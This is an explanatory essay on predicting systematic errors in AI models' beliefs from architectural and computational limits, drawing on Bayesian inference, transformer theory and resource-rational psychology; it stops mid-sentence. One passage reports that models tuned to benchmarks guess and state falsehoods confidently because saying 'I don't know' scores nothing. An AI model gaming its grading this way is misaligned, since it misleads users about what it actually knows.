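# Predicting systematic errors in AI beliefs from architectural limits on inference

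## Ideal inference, trained networks and what counts as a predictable error

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training tunes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, contain a network whose basic task is to take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A network's belief is the probability it assigns to a statement or outcome, such as a particular next token. An observer can read a belief from the output probabilities, from estimates the model states in words, or from the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network.

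Probability theory determines what an ideal reasoner should believe given the evidence, and training pushes a network toward those beliefs. The network often cannot reach them because it has a fixed number of layers, limited memory and limited computation. Engineers know these limits before training starts, so it seems possible, at least in principle, to work out from the design where the network's beliefs will be wrong, in which direction and by how much. These errors are systematic, meaning that they recur in the same direction under the same conditions rather than scattering randomly.

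### Bayes' rule and the ideal prediction

Bayes' rule specifies how a belief should change given new evidence, and medical screening is the usual example. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) describes a region where 1% of women have breast cancer. Mammograms come out positive for 90% of women with the disease and 9% of women without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

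The 1% is the prior, the belief before the test. The 90% and the 9% are likelihoods, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. The belief after the test is the posterior. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive; of the other 990, about 89 test positive as well. That makes 98 positive tests and 9 cancers, or 9.2%. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, write out the same sum as a formula:

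$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.01\times 0.9+0.99\times 0.09}\approx 0.09$$

When Gigerenzer put the question to 160 gynaecologists, 60% answered 80% to 90%, and another 19% answered 1%. The error is systematic because the majority were wrong in the same direction and by about the same amount. It also depends on how much arithmetic the question requires. Readers given percentages have to multiply by the prevalence, which head counts already include. Feufel and colleagues tested 577 medical students before any teaching and found that 36% correctly solved a problem in percentages and 68% a problem in head counts. The two problems were different puzzles, one about poisonous mushrooms and one about men in a choir, so format may not explain the whole gap, but the meta-analyses Feufel and colleagues cite also found better performance with head counts.

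Predicting what happens next takes one more step. Suppose the woman has a second mammogram, and suppose the two tests err independently once her true condition is given. If she has cancer, the second test is positive with probability 0.9; if not, 0.09. Weighting these by the posterior gives 0.092 × 0.9 + 0.908 × 0.09, or about 16%. This is the posterior predictive: every hypothesis's forecast, averaged with weights from Bayes' rule. In general, for a hidden quantity θ, a context *c* (the evidence so far) and a next outcome *y*,

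$$p(y\mid c)=\int p(y\mid\theta,c)\,p(\theta\mid c)\,d\theta .$$

### Why training leads towards it

Predictive networks usually train on cross-entropy, also known as log loss. If a network gave probability *q* to the outcome that occurred, its loss is −log *q*, which is zero when *q* is 1 and very large when *q* is close to 0.

Now imagine very many training tasks. For each, a simulator draws θ from the prior, generates a context from it and then generates the next outcome. The network sees the context but never θ. Among all the tasks that happen to produce the same context *c*, the different values of θ turn up in proportion to their posterior probability, so the outcomes follow the posterior predictive *p*(*y* | *c*). The average loss at that context is therefore

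$$-\sum_y p\log q \;=\; -\sum_y p\log p \;+\; \sum_y p\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

The first term on the right is the ideal predictor's remaining uncertainty, which the network cannot affect. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q*, which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Averaging over contexts shows that the network's excess loss over the ideal equals the expected KL divergence from the ideal prediction to the network's. The rest of the subject relies on this result.

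Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, gave an early statement of this for networks that learn from simulated datasets, which they called prior-data fitted networks. Training these networks requires only the ability to draw samples, and never involves computing a posterior. The proof matters less here than a point Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) make in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, that the result holds for any architecture and so leaves open whether a particular one can represent or learn the ideal function.

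The mammogram example shows how unevenly training pushes a network towards ideal inference. A predictor that ignores the prevalence, and takes a positive test to mean a 90% chance of cancer, gives a second positive test a probability of 82% instead of 16%. This adds about 1.46 bits of loss per prediction. A predictor that ignores the first test gives a second positive a probability of 9.8%, which adds only 0.03 bits, although it puts the chance of cancer at 1% instead of 9%. Since fewer than one woman in ten tests positive, those cases add only 0.003 bits to its average loss. A belief can therefore be wrong by a factor of nine and add almost nothing to the training loss, if it has little effect on the next prediction or the situation is rare.

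Experiments support the claim about rarity. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) compared trained networks with a very computationally intensive approximation of the exact answer. The networks came close, and the remaining gap was mostly at dataset sizes that were rare in training. Larger models did not fully remove it. On some problems with exact solutions, Müller and colleagues found that the networks' confidence intervals were nearly indistinguishable from the true ones.

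Whether a network's output counts as an error depends partly on the loss it was trained with. *Learning to Infer* (Li and Yang, 2026) shows that squared error leads towards the posterior mean, while cross-entropy on model labels leads towards the posterior probabilities of the models. A network that returns an average no single hypothesis supports may therefore be giving the ideal answer for its loss. A correct belief can also look wrong through bad luck. If the correct probability that a woman has cancer is 9%, a 9% belief is not an error even if she turns out to have it. Even the exact posterior predictive incurs some loss because the context is finite. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) separates this "posterior variance" from the "Bayes gap", the part that depends on the model.

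### Transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as having two parts. One mixes information across positions in the text. The other, a small feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position's vector separately.

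The mixing part is attention. At every position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. It compares the current query with the keys of all positions so far, turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$y_t=\sum_{i\le t} w_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad w_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j)} .$$

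The model runs several such "heads" in parallel in each layer. It keeps every past key and value exactly, so its memory and the work per token both grow with the length of the text. The number of layers stays fixed. A transformer with 40 layers performs 40 rounds of mixing and transforming before it produces a token, however hard the question is. It can get more rounds only by first writing out intermediate text, called a chain of thought.

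A recurrent network, by contrast, reads one token at a time and uses each token to update a state of fixed size. It performs more sequential steps on longer texts, but all the information it retains must fit in that state, however long the text is.

State-space models are a modern relative. Their state is a matrix with the update

$$S_t=S_{t-1}A_t+v_tB_t ,$$

where $A_t$ controls how much of the old state survives and $B_t$ how the new information enters. The update is linear in the old state, while a classic recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the result a fading memory, since it compresses the whole past into a bounded space and loses detail as the text gets longer.

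Hybrid models combine attention layers with state-space layers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced half the attention layers of a 32-billion-parameter transformer with state-space layers and trained the resulting hybrid further. Its average score on reasoning benchmarks was within about 1% of the original transformer's after the same further training. Two architectures with quite different memories can thus have nearly the same average score, so such scores are a poor way to detect the effects of an architectural limit.

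### Where a wrong belief can come from

When a network assigns a wrong probability, the architecture is only one suspect.

The training data may differ from the world. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) isolated the effect of such a difference. They trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols in which each symbol stood for a pair of coordinates that evolved independently, then tested them on sequences with shuffled labels, which destroys the independence. An exact Bayesian predictor that keeps the training assumptions can only fit two independent chains, so it continues to predict worse than one that knows the source, however long the sequence gets. On one set of shuffled sequences, this Bayesian predictor lost 2.299 bits per token relative to a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer lost 2.309. Nearly all of the transformer's error was therefore what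 ideal inference from false assumptions would produce, and only about 0.01 bits per token was due to the architecture and training.

Data can also be too sparse to settle a question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining (its initial training on a large body of text) to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The argument for this prediction uses no property of transformers.

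The architecture may also be unable to represent the ideal function. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a straight line, which cannot separate a round region from its surroundings however much data is available. Müller and colleagues guarantee an exact match with the posterior predictive only if some setting of the weights produces it. For transformers, the standard example is PARITY, the task of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, describe a 2020 proof that, under two formal models of attention, no transformer can compute PARITY for every input length. Later work constructed a transformer that can, using the softer kind of attention in the formula above. Such impossibility results apply to the formal model in the proof and may not hold if the assumptions change slightly.

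Training may also fail to find a function that the architecture can represent, and PARITY is an example. Its answer flips whenever any single digit flips, and Hahn and Rofin show that a transformer that fits such a sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum, where a slight change to the weights ruins the fit. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that PARITY is unlearnable for long enough inputs. At those lengths, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely has many strings on which no single flip changes the output, while PARITY has none. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) also suggests that the model may be large enough but that a rugged loss landscape may keep gradient descent, the usual training method, from reaching the solution. Training also generally favors simple functions, which can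 keep it from finding the ideal one.

Finally, a model's report can differ from the belief behind it. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, to be given only if known. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong, which suggests that the underlying probabilities did not strongly favour any date. They attribute such guessing to how models are graded. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns a tenth of a point on average. A model tuned for such tests can therefore state a falsehood confidently even when its underlying belief is reasonable.

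Strictly speaking, only the inability to represent a function is an architectural limit, because only that holds however the network is trained. But architecture can also make a function hard to learn. The transformer's design causes the steep minima around PARITY, even if a better training method might reach them.

Separating the sources of error takes deliberate experiments. Hülskamp and colleagues divide a network's distance from the posterior predictive into an estimation error from finite training data, an optimization error from imperfect training, and an approximation error from the architecture. The estimation error should shrink roughly in proportion to the number of training datasets. To study the other two, they train several copies of the network from different random starts and show that the average error splits exactly into a part all copies share and a part that averaging their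 predictions removes. Disagreement between copies reveals only the removable part. An architectural limit belongs to the shared part, since every copy has the same architecture, and can be seen only by comparing predictions with a known correct answer. This is why so much of the evidence comes from small artificial tasks with exact posteriors, which Agarwal and colleagues call Bayesian wind tunnels.

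Even when the ideal answer is known, an error can be attributed to the wrong cause. In another of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, the code that maps pairs to symbols changes from sequence to sequence, and the network has to discover it. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token in two runs, against 0.038 for the exact Bayesian. Both losses are close to the 0.124 bits lost by a Bayesian who doesn't know that the symbols stand for pairs, so the small networks erred much as if the hidden structure did not exist. Eight-layer networks nearly closed the gap, but they also had more training and a different schedule, as Feder and Urbanke acknowledge, so the comparison can't show whether two layers are too few to represent the solution.

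### What makes a forecast testable

It is easy to find a limit that explains a network's mistake after the mistake is known. A forecast must run a greater risk of being wrong. It must be dated before the error is measured and state the error's direction and size. It must also specify the architecture, task, input lengths and training for which the error will appear.

Much of the existing theory meets only part of this. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) treats several mathematical accounts of transformers as predictive theories and uses each to label tasks hard or easy. Under the sensitivity theory, for example, a task is hard if the number of single-digit flips that change the answer, averaged over inputs, grows in proportion to the input length. PARITY is hard by this definition. For Majority (are there more ones than zeros?), the average grows only with the square root of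 the length, so the task is labelled easy, which the paper uses as shorthand for "not hard". Such a label gives the condition, but not whether the network's probability will be too high or too low, or by how much.

Feder and Urbanke come nearer to the full standard. For the shuffled labels, they derived an eventual loss of 2.237 bits from the training assumptions alone, then measured 2.309 bits at 1,024 tokens. In a further test, they replaced part of the source in the middle of a sequence. The theory implies that changing both coordinates adds exactly twice as much loss as changing one, which comes to 0.345 bits, and they measured 0.350. This second result is weaker evidence because, as they point out, any predictor that treats the two coordinates separately and alike would show the doubling, Bayesian or not. A close match to 2.237 is much less likely to occur by accident. The predictions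 and measurements appeared in the same paper, so readers have to trust that the predictions came first.

A larger reservation is that these are forecasts that the transformer will behave like an ideal Bayesian with the wrong assumptions. They concern the training data and succeed to the extent that the architecture doesn't matter. In the same shuffled-label test, after only 32 tokens, the two-layer transformer was 0.209 bits worse than the exact Bayesian, and four-layer versions cut that to 0.062. A forecast from architectural limits would have to predict these gaps, but no theory in the paper gives either number in advance.

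### Is Bayes the right standard?

Measuring errors against the posterior predictive assumes that it is a sensible baseline. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo (2020) argues that ideal Bayesian reasoning is a poor guide to minds with finite resources. He rejects the philosophical position that Bayesianism defines ideal rationality and that less ideal reasoners are best understood by comparison with it. He does not object to Bayesian statistics.

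Ngo's main argument is that the ideal is a different kind of thing from thinking. He compares it to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up the best action for every possible input in a gigantic table. Blockhead behaves perfectly, but studying it would teach nobody how intelligence works. A fully general Bayesian reasoner is just as remote from real thinking, since it must list every way the universe could be and simulate each one. Ngo adds a dialogue to show that imitating single features of the ideal can make a limited reasoner worse. In it, a literal-minded character tries to become more Bayesian and keeps getting bad advice. Copying the ideal would mean considering every sceptical hypothesis. It would also mean no longer testing her ideas by making predictions before the evidence comes in, because ideal Bayesians gain nothing from doing so.

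In a reply to the essay, one commenter compared the ideal to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency. Writing its equations on a car's engine doesn't improve the mileage, but a good engine designer knows them. The commenter added that optics doesn't improve anyone's eyes but does let a person work out that a line that looks bent is really straight. Another commenter listed many idealized limits that science uses every day, including the analysis of how an algorithm's running time grows with its input. Ngo granted that the last example was interesting because its success had not been obvious beforehand. A third commenter suggested that the usefulness of such limits has to be shown again in each new field, and mentioned matrix-multiplication methods that are the fastest in theory but useless in practice.

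The optics reply seems right for trained networks, but only as a way to measure their outputs. An ideal can be a standard for measuring error without being a goal. Ngo himself accepts that a degree of belief is a function of prior beliefs and evidence, and that we should judge its quality with a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score. In the artificial tasks, the training distribution is also explicit and small, so we can calculate the ideal predictions without simulating universes. However, Feder and Urbanke concede that agreement in loss does not show that a network computes a posterior, and Blockhead would pass the same test. To predict where a limited network will depart from the ideal, we have to study the process that Ngo says the ideal leaves out.

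His objection has more force for language models because nobody wrote down the prior behind the text of the internet. Feder and Urbanke expect the correspondence to break where training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, because then there is no ideal predictor for the network to imitate. An analyst can also respond to almost any odd answer by looking for a prior under which it would have been correct. So analysts making a forecast about a language model have to state the prior they assume, along with the other conditions, before anyone looks at the answers.

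## How the cost of computation produces biases

Ngo objected that the Bayesian ideal leaves out the process of thinking. Psychologists ran into the same gap when they tried to explain human error. Bayes' rule gives the answer to the mammogram problem, but it doesn't explain why most gynaecologists erred in the same direction. Resource-rational analysis tries to fill this gap by accounting for the computation that thinking requires. The analyst keeps the Bayesian answer as the goal, applies a penalty for each step of reasoning towards it, and works out what errors the best strategy under that penalty would make.

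### From a problem to a predicted error

*Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) sets out the method in four steps. The analyst first states the problem and its ideal solution. The second step is to assume which elementary operations the reasoner can perform and how much time or other resources each one takes. One such operation might be drawing a sample from the posterior, which takes one second. The analyst then finds the strategy that makes the best use of those operations, and finally compares its output with real behaviour. If they disagree, the analyst revises the problem or the assumptions about the reasoner and repeats the process.

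The third step is an optimization. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy as the one with the highest expected utility minus the expected cost of computation:

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of }h)]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running }h]\Big)$$

Here *H* is the set of strategies the reasoner's brain can run, and *u* is the value of the resulting judgment. The cost is an opportunity cost, because time and effort spent on this question are not available for the next one. If computation took no time or effort and *H* included exact inference, the best strategy would be the ideal one. Any bias in *h*\* therefore comes from the opportunity cost or from the limited set of strategies in *H*.

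Solving this equation in one's head would be harder than solving the original problem, but people don't have to. Lieder and Griffiths assume that evolution, development and learning have already done most of the optimizing, and that people use the resulting strategy. In a neural network, training takes the place of evolution. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that people's adaptation is imperfect and that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

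### Deciding from very few samples

Suppose a reasoner can't compute a posterior but can draw samples from it, each one a way the world might be. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) calculates how many samples such a reasoner should draw before choosing between two options.

Let *p* be the posterior probability that the likelier option is correct. The ideal reasoner always picks that option and is right with probability *p*. The sampler imagines *k* worlds and goes with the majority. If *q* is the chance that the majority favours the likelier option, the sampler is right with probability

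$$qp+(1-q)(1-p).$$

With one sample, *q* equals *p*. When *p* is 0.7, the ideal reasoner is right 70% of the time and the one-sample reasoner 58%, a gap close to the largest possible. Averaged over problems with *p* between 0.5 and 1, the first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing: accuracy is 50% with guessing, 66.7% with one sample, 70% with three, 71.4% with five, and 75% with unlimited samples.

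Because sampling takes time, a reasoner who draws fewer samples can earn more overall despite making more mistakes. Suppose a correct choice earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and acting on a choice takes as long as drawing five samples. If one unit of time is the time needed to draw a sample, the one-sample reasoner earns a third of a point every six units, or 0.056 points per unit. The three-sample reasoner earns 0.4 points every eight units, or 0.050 per unit. With this scoring, Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. If mistakes lose no points and a sample takes as long as an action, the best policy is to guess at random. When each takes one second, a reasoner can make a hundred guesses in a hundred seconds and get about fifty right. Drawing even one sample before each choice would leave time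 for at most fifty choices.

A one-sample reasoner picks each option about as often as that option is correct, which is called probability matching. People do this too. Vul and colleagues discuss data from more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. The group's average answers fitted a Bayesian model almost perfectly, but the individuals did not look Bayesian. Each person seemed to have adopted one rule or a few, and more probable rules were more common across the group.

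Other evidence points the opposite way. Lieder and Griffiths report that people judging which way a cloud of dots is moving gather more evidence before answering than would maximize their reward. Probability matching is also only partly a systematic error in the sense used here. The loss of accuracy is predictable, but the individual mistakes scatter and the average belief is right. A cruder inference mechanism is needed to produce a belief that is biased in one direction.

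### Anchoring as stopping early

Drawing even one fair sample from a complicated posterior can be very hard. Statisticians often approximate one with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts from any guess and repeatedly proposes a small change. The algorithm always accepts a more probable value, and accepts a less probable one with a probability equal to the new value's probability divided by the current value's. After enough steps the current guess is a fair sample, but before then it is still biased towards the starting point.

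In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) found that decisions can be reasonably accurate long before the starting point stops affecting the estimate. When time is valuable, a reasoner may therefore do best to stop while the estimate is still biased. Psychologists have known the resulting error as anchoring since the 1970s. In a demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman, people's estimates of the share of African countries in the United Nations shifted towards a number from a wheel of fortune.

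A simplified calculation shows where the bias comes from. Suppose the first guess is 100 units off and each step removes, on average, a fifth of the remaining error. Each unit of final error adds one point to a penalty, and so does each step. The total penalty is lowest after 14 steps, with 4.4 units of error left. If each step adds five points instead, the total is lowest after 7 steps, with 21 units left. Each step removes less error than the one before but adds the same number of points, so the best stopping point always leaves some error.

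This is much closer to a usable forecast, because it predicts that the error points towards the anchor and grows as the penalty for taking time rises. If the reasoner chooses the number of steps in advance, the remaining error is also a fixed fraction of the initial distance, so a more distant anchor leaves a larger error. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction about time experimentally and concluded that people adapt their number of adjustments and come close to the best trade-off between speed and accuracy.

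This account applies to a transformer only if its layers refine a running guess, so that the fixed number of layers corresponds to the fixed number of adjustments. Nothing in the transformer's design guarantees that they do.

### Pulling probabilities towards one half

Samples can also distort a stated probability. Someone who imagines five days of English weather and finds rain on all five should not report a 100% chance of rain, because five samples are too few to justify certainty. A sensible correction is to mix in a prior, as in the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020. The reasoner draws *N* samples, adds *b* imaginary samples of each outcome, and reports the resulting fraction. With *N* = 5 and *b* = 1, five rainy samples give 6/7, or 86%.

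For an event to which the reasoner's underlying belief gives probability *p*, the average report is

$$\frac{Np+b}{N+2b}.$$

With the same values of *N* and *b*, an event with a 95% probability gets an average report of 82%, and one with a 5% probability gets 18%. Only a probability of 50% is unchanged on average. If event probabilities follow the assumed prior, this correction minimizes the expected squared error for five samples, even though it biases reports of extreme probabilities toward 50%.

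The correction also makes a set of judgments incoherent, because the reasoner applies it to each question separately. For any events *A* and *B*, probability theory requires

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0.$$

The Bayesian Sampler adds the same amount, *b*/(*N* + 2*b*), to every term, which here is 1/7. Two terms have a plus sign and one has a minus, so one of these additions is left over and the sum is 0.14. An identity with equal numbers of plus and minus signs should still sum to zero, and one with two more plus signs than minus signs should sum to twice as much, 0.29. Experiments with people show this pattern.

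Repeated judgments should vary in a characteristic way as well. The model gives them a variance of

$$\frac{N}{(N+2b)^2}\,p(1-p),$$

which is largest at one half and falls towards zero at either end. Plotted against the average judgment, it forms an upside-down U. In the example, repeated answers about a 50% event have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and those about a 95% event only 7.

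A rival model, Costello and Watts's "probability theory plus noise", predicts nearly all of this without a prior. In this model, the reasoner sometimes misreads a sample, counting a yes as a no or the reverse. If that happens one time in seven, the average reports are again 82% and 18%, although this model treats the bias as a fault and the earlier one treats it as good statistics.

### Putting a price on changing a belief

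The accounts so far depend on a particular algorithm. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, left the algorithm open and put a price on the change in belief itself. Their reasoner starts with a belief $q_{t-1}$, sees new data, and would ideally move to the Bayesian posterior $p_t$. The reasoner picks the new belief $q_t$ that minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}).$$

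The first term penalizes distance from the right answer and the second penalizes distance from the old belief, at a price λ. The solution is a compromise that multiplies the two distributions together after raising each to a power, 1/(1+λ) for the posterior and λ/(1+λ) for the old belief. The posterior already contains the old belief as its prior, so the old belief enters twice and its two powers add up to one. What remains is

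$$q_t\;\propto\;L_t^{\,1/(1+\lambda)}\,q_{t-1},$$

where $L_t$ is the likelihood of the new data. The price of computation falls entirely on the evidence. A reasoner with little capacity keeps the prior at full strength and discounts what she has just seen.

Zhu and colleagues checked this against a meta-analysis of experiments in which people see coloured chips drawn from one of two bags and judge which bag it is. Bayes' rule gives the evidence and the prior a weight of 1 each. Under the theory, the evidence can have any weight between 0 and 1, but the prior's weight must be exactly 1. The pooled estimate for the evidence was 0.47, a large effect in the predicted direction. The estimate for the prior was 0.90, modestly below the predicted value, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91 that excludes 1.

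The rule does worse on the mammogram problem. A positive test multiplies the odds of cancer by ten. With a weight of 0.47, it would multiply them by about three, giving the woman a 2.9% chance of cancer instead of the correct 9.2%. Most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists overestimated the chance. They overreacted to the test or ignored the prevalence, and no value of λ in this rule produces either error.

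A slightly different cost produces different errors. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues, 2021) models an observer who watches coin flips and estimates the coin's chance of heads. The cost depends on the belief the observer ends up holding, and the paper considers two versions. A precision cost penalizes sharp beliefs, on the reasoning that a brain needs more neurons or spikes to encode finer detail. An unpredictability cost penalizes believing that the world is random, since a random world is harder to act in.

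With a precision cost, the observer raises the whole posterior to the power 1/(1+λ) after every flip. Earlier flips therefore count for less with each new one, and the estimate never settles. In the long run, the observer has an effective memory of 1/λ flips. With an unpredictability cost, the observer forgets nothing but comes to overestimate the bias of a biased coin. When λ is above 1, even a fair coin never looks fair, and the estimated probability of heads can jump from one side of 0.5 to the other as the count of heads changes.

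Both costs sound reasonable, but they can bias estimates in opposite directions. If a coin comes up heads 10% of the time and λ is 0.5 in both versions, their formulas give a long-run estimate that averages 30% under the precision cost and is about 4% under the unpredictability cost.

### Amortized inference in a small network

Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2020) proposed an account that can explain both underreaction and overreaction to evidence. It uses amortized inference, which means learning one fast mapping from evidence to beliefs instead of doing a new calculation for each case. The network that learns the mapping is too small to be accurate on every question, so it is most accurate on questions like those it was trained on. Whether it underreacts or overreacts to evidence depends on the training questions.

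A toy example shows how a network's limited capacity can produce both underreaction and overreaction. A player sees one red chip drawn from either bag A or bag B, which are equally likely, and must estimate the probability that it came from bag A. In the weak game, 60% of the chips in bag A and 40% of those in bag B are red. In the strong game, the figures are 90% and 10%. The correct answer is therefore 60% in the weak game and 90% in the strong one. Suppose the network is too small to distinguish the games and must give the same answer in both. Under cross-entropy, the best single answer is the average of the correct ones, weighted by how often each game appears in training. If 80% of the training games are weak, the network learns to answer 66%, which badly underreacts in the strong game. If 80% are strong, it learns to answer 84%, which badly overreacts in the weak game.

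The network has the same limit in both cases, and the training mix determines which error is large. This explanation fits machine learning better than any of the sampling accounts do, because a trained network is an amortized reasoner by construction. It might also account for the gynaecologists' errors, if they had learned to read mammograms mostly from patients in whom the prevalence hardly mattered. Testing that would require a record of every case the doctors learned from, which nobody has, though such a record can exist for a network.

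### Incoherent probabilities in language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths tested the Bayesian Sampler's predictions on four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, and the 70-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They wrote 24 pairs of events, half about English weather on a random day in 2025 and half about politics and society. One pair was Britain having left the EU and Greece having left the EU. For each pair of events, *A* and *B*, they asked separately for the probability of *A*, of *B*, of both, of either, and of each without the other. The instructions allowed only a number as the answer, so the models could not reason in text.

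Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight identities that should equal zero. In all four models, an identity's deviation from zero depended on how many more plus signs than minus signs it had, as it does in people. The researchers also asked each question five times, sampling answers from the models' learned probabilities, and found the inverted U in the variance. Within each family, the larger model's identities were closer to zero and its answers varied less, but no model was fully coherent.

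The match with people is striking, but it is weak evidence for the Bayesian Sampler. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a model that answered 50% to everything would show the same pattern in the identities, with deviations of 0.5 and 1. The upside-down U rules out a constant answer, but answers that must lie between 0 and 1 can't vary much when their average is near either end, so many kinds of noise would produce some version of that curve. Zhu and Griffiths concede that the results do not distinguish their preferred model from the noise model.

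Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler for a theoretical reason. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, then by de Finetti's theorem any next-word prediction can be written as an average over hidden causes, weighted by their posterior probability. They treat the hidden cause as the event's underlying probability, and the result resembles the Bayesian Sampler's formula. Word order does matter in text, and they offer the assumption only as a useful approximation at the level of meaning. Even if the assumption holds, the argument doesn't determine *N* or *b*, and no one has identified anything in GPT-4 that draws five samples. The improvement with size is what one would expect from a computational limit, but the four models also differed in training data and training compute.

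A stricter test would estimate *N* and *b* from the identities with one surplus plus sign and from the variance at one half. Those two values would then determine the average report for every other event, and its variance, with no parameters left to adjust.

### Memory and choice in a button game

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the correct belief is known at every moment. A player faces four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three blocked in any round, and then names the biased one. Forty-six people completed 100 games each, and a broad range of language models, most from 2024 and 2025, played more than 55,000 games in a text version.

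People succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Guiomar and colleagues measured the loss from poor inference by comparing each player's final answer with the one Bayes' rule would give from the same button presses. They attributed the remaining loss, relative to a near-optimal player, to a poor choice of buttons. Across models, the loss from poor inference tracked overall success almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.99. Only the models that reasoned at length did better in longer games, while the others largely failed to use the extra evidence.

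Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a model of the player with four kinds of parameter. Two of these matter most here. The player keeps a running tally *h* for each button and updates it with each observation's log-likelihood ℓ (measured relative to the average across buttons):

$$h_t=(1-\beta)\,h_{t-1}+\ell_t .$$

If β is zero, the player's memory is perfect. A positive β makes the player forgetful, so late evidence counts for more, while a negative β makes the player stubborn, so early evidence counts for more. A second parameter, κ, multiplies the tally before it becomes a belief. When κ is small, choices are nearly random, and when it is large, the player consistently chooses the leading button. The other two parameters represent a fixed preference for certain buttons and a tendency to press blocked ones.

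The weak models had a small κ and a β well above or below zero. In most of the models that can reason at length, more reasoning moved β towards zero and raised κ. In one example game, the evidence first favoured button C and then shifted to A. The open model gpt-oss-20b switched to A when it reasoned at length but stuck with C when it reasoned little. More reasoning helped much less with choosing which buttons to press, and the most skilled quarter of the human players still did much better at this than every model.

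These parameters describe behaviour. Guiomar and colleagues did not derive them from any architecture or compare them with the costs above, but the comparison can be made. In the same form, computation-limited updating has β = 0 and κ below 1, while a precision cost gives a positive β and κ = 1 − β. Neither can produce a negative β, so neither explains the stubborn models. κ is also a poor measure of belief, because a player who always picks the leading button gets a high κ no matter how unsure they are. A simpler finding does support the resource-rational account, which is that more computation made most of these models more nearly Bayesian. This finding compares the same model at two levels of effort, so it does not depend on the other ways in which models trained to reason at length differ from the rest.

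### Can a cost explain any bias?

The standard objection is that the analyst chooses the cost. An analyst can explain overestimates of small probabilities by assigning a cost to precision, and underestimates by assigning one to unpredictability. The coin example, which gave 30% or 4% depending on the cost, shows how much freedom this gives the analyst. Griffiths and colleagues mention that in John Anderson's rational analysis, an older version of the method, the analyst iterates when predictions fail and has no rule for when to stop, which would worry critics of rational models. Lieder and Griffiths add a rule that lets the analyst stop once the assumptions about the machinery are realistic, even if people still deviate substantially from the predictions. This rule permits the conclusion that people are not resource-rational, but it doesn't fix the cost before the data come in.

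The opposite problem, where different mechanisms produce the same bias, is just as serious. In the long run, the precision cost with λ = 0.2 gives exactly the same average estimates as the Bayesian Sampler with five samples and *b* = 1. In the journal version of the updating theory, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), the rule's predictions agree with those of several models of the underlying process. This agreement supports the rule's generality, but it also means that a good fit won't identify the process. Other measurements can, such as whether recent flips count for more than old ones, which they should under a precision cost but not under the Bayesian Sampler, whose formula ignores order.

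Neural networks offer a better reply than psychology could. Nobody knows the brain's elementary operations or what they cost, but a network's depth, width and number of operations are on record. Lieder and Griffiths take over from computer science the idea of bounded optimality, under which a program is optimal for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. For a network trained on cross-entropy, that becomes

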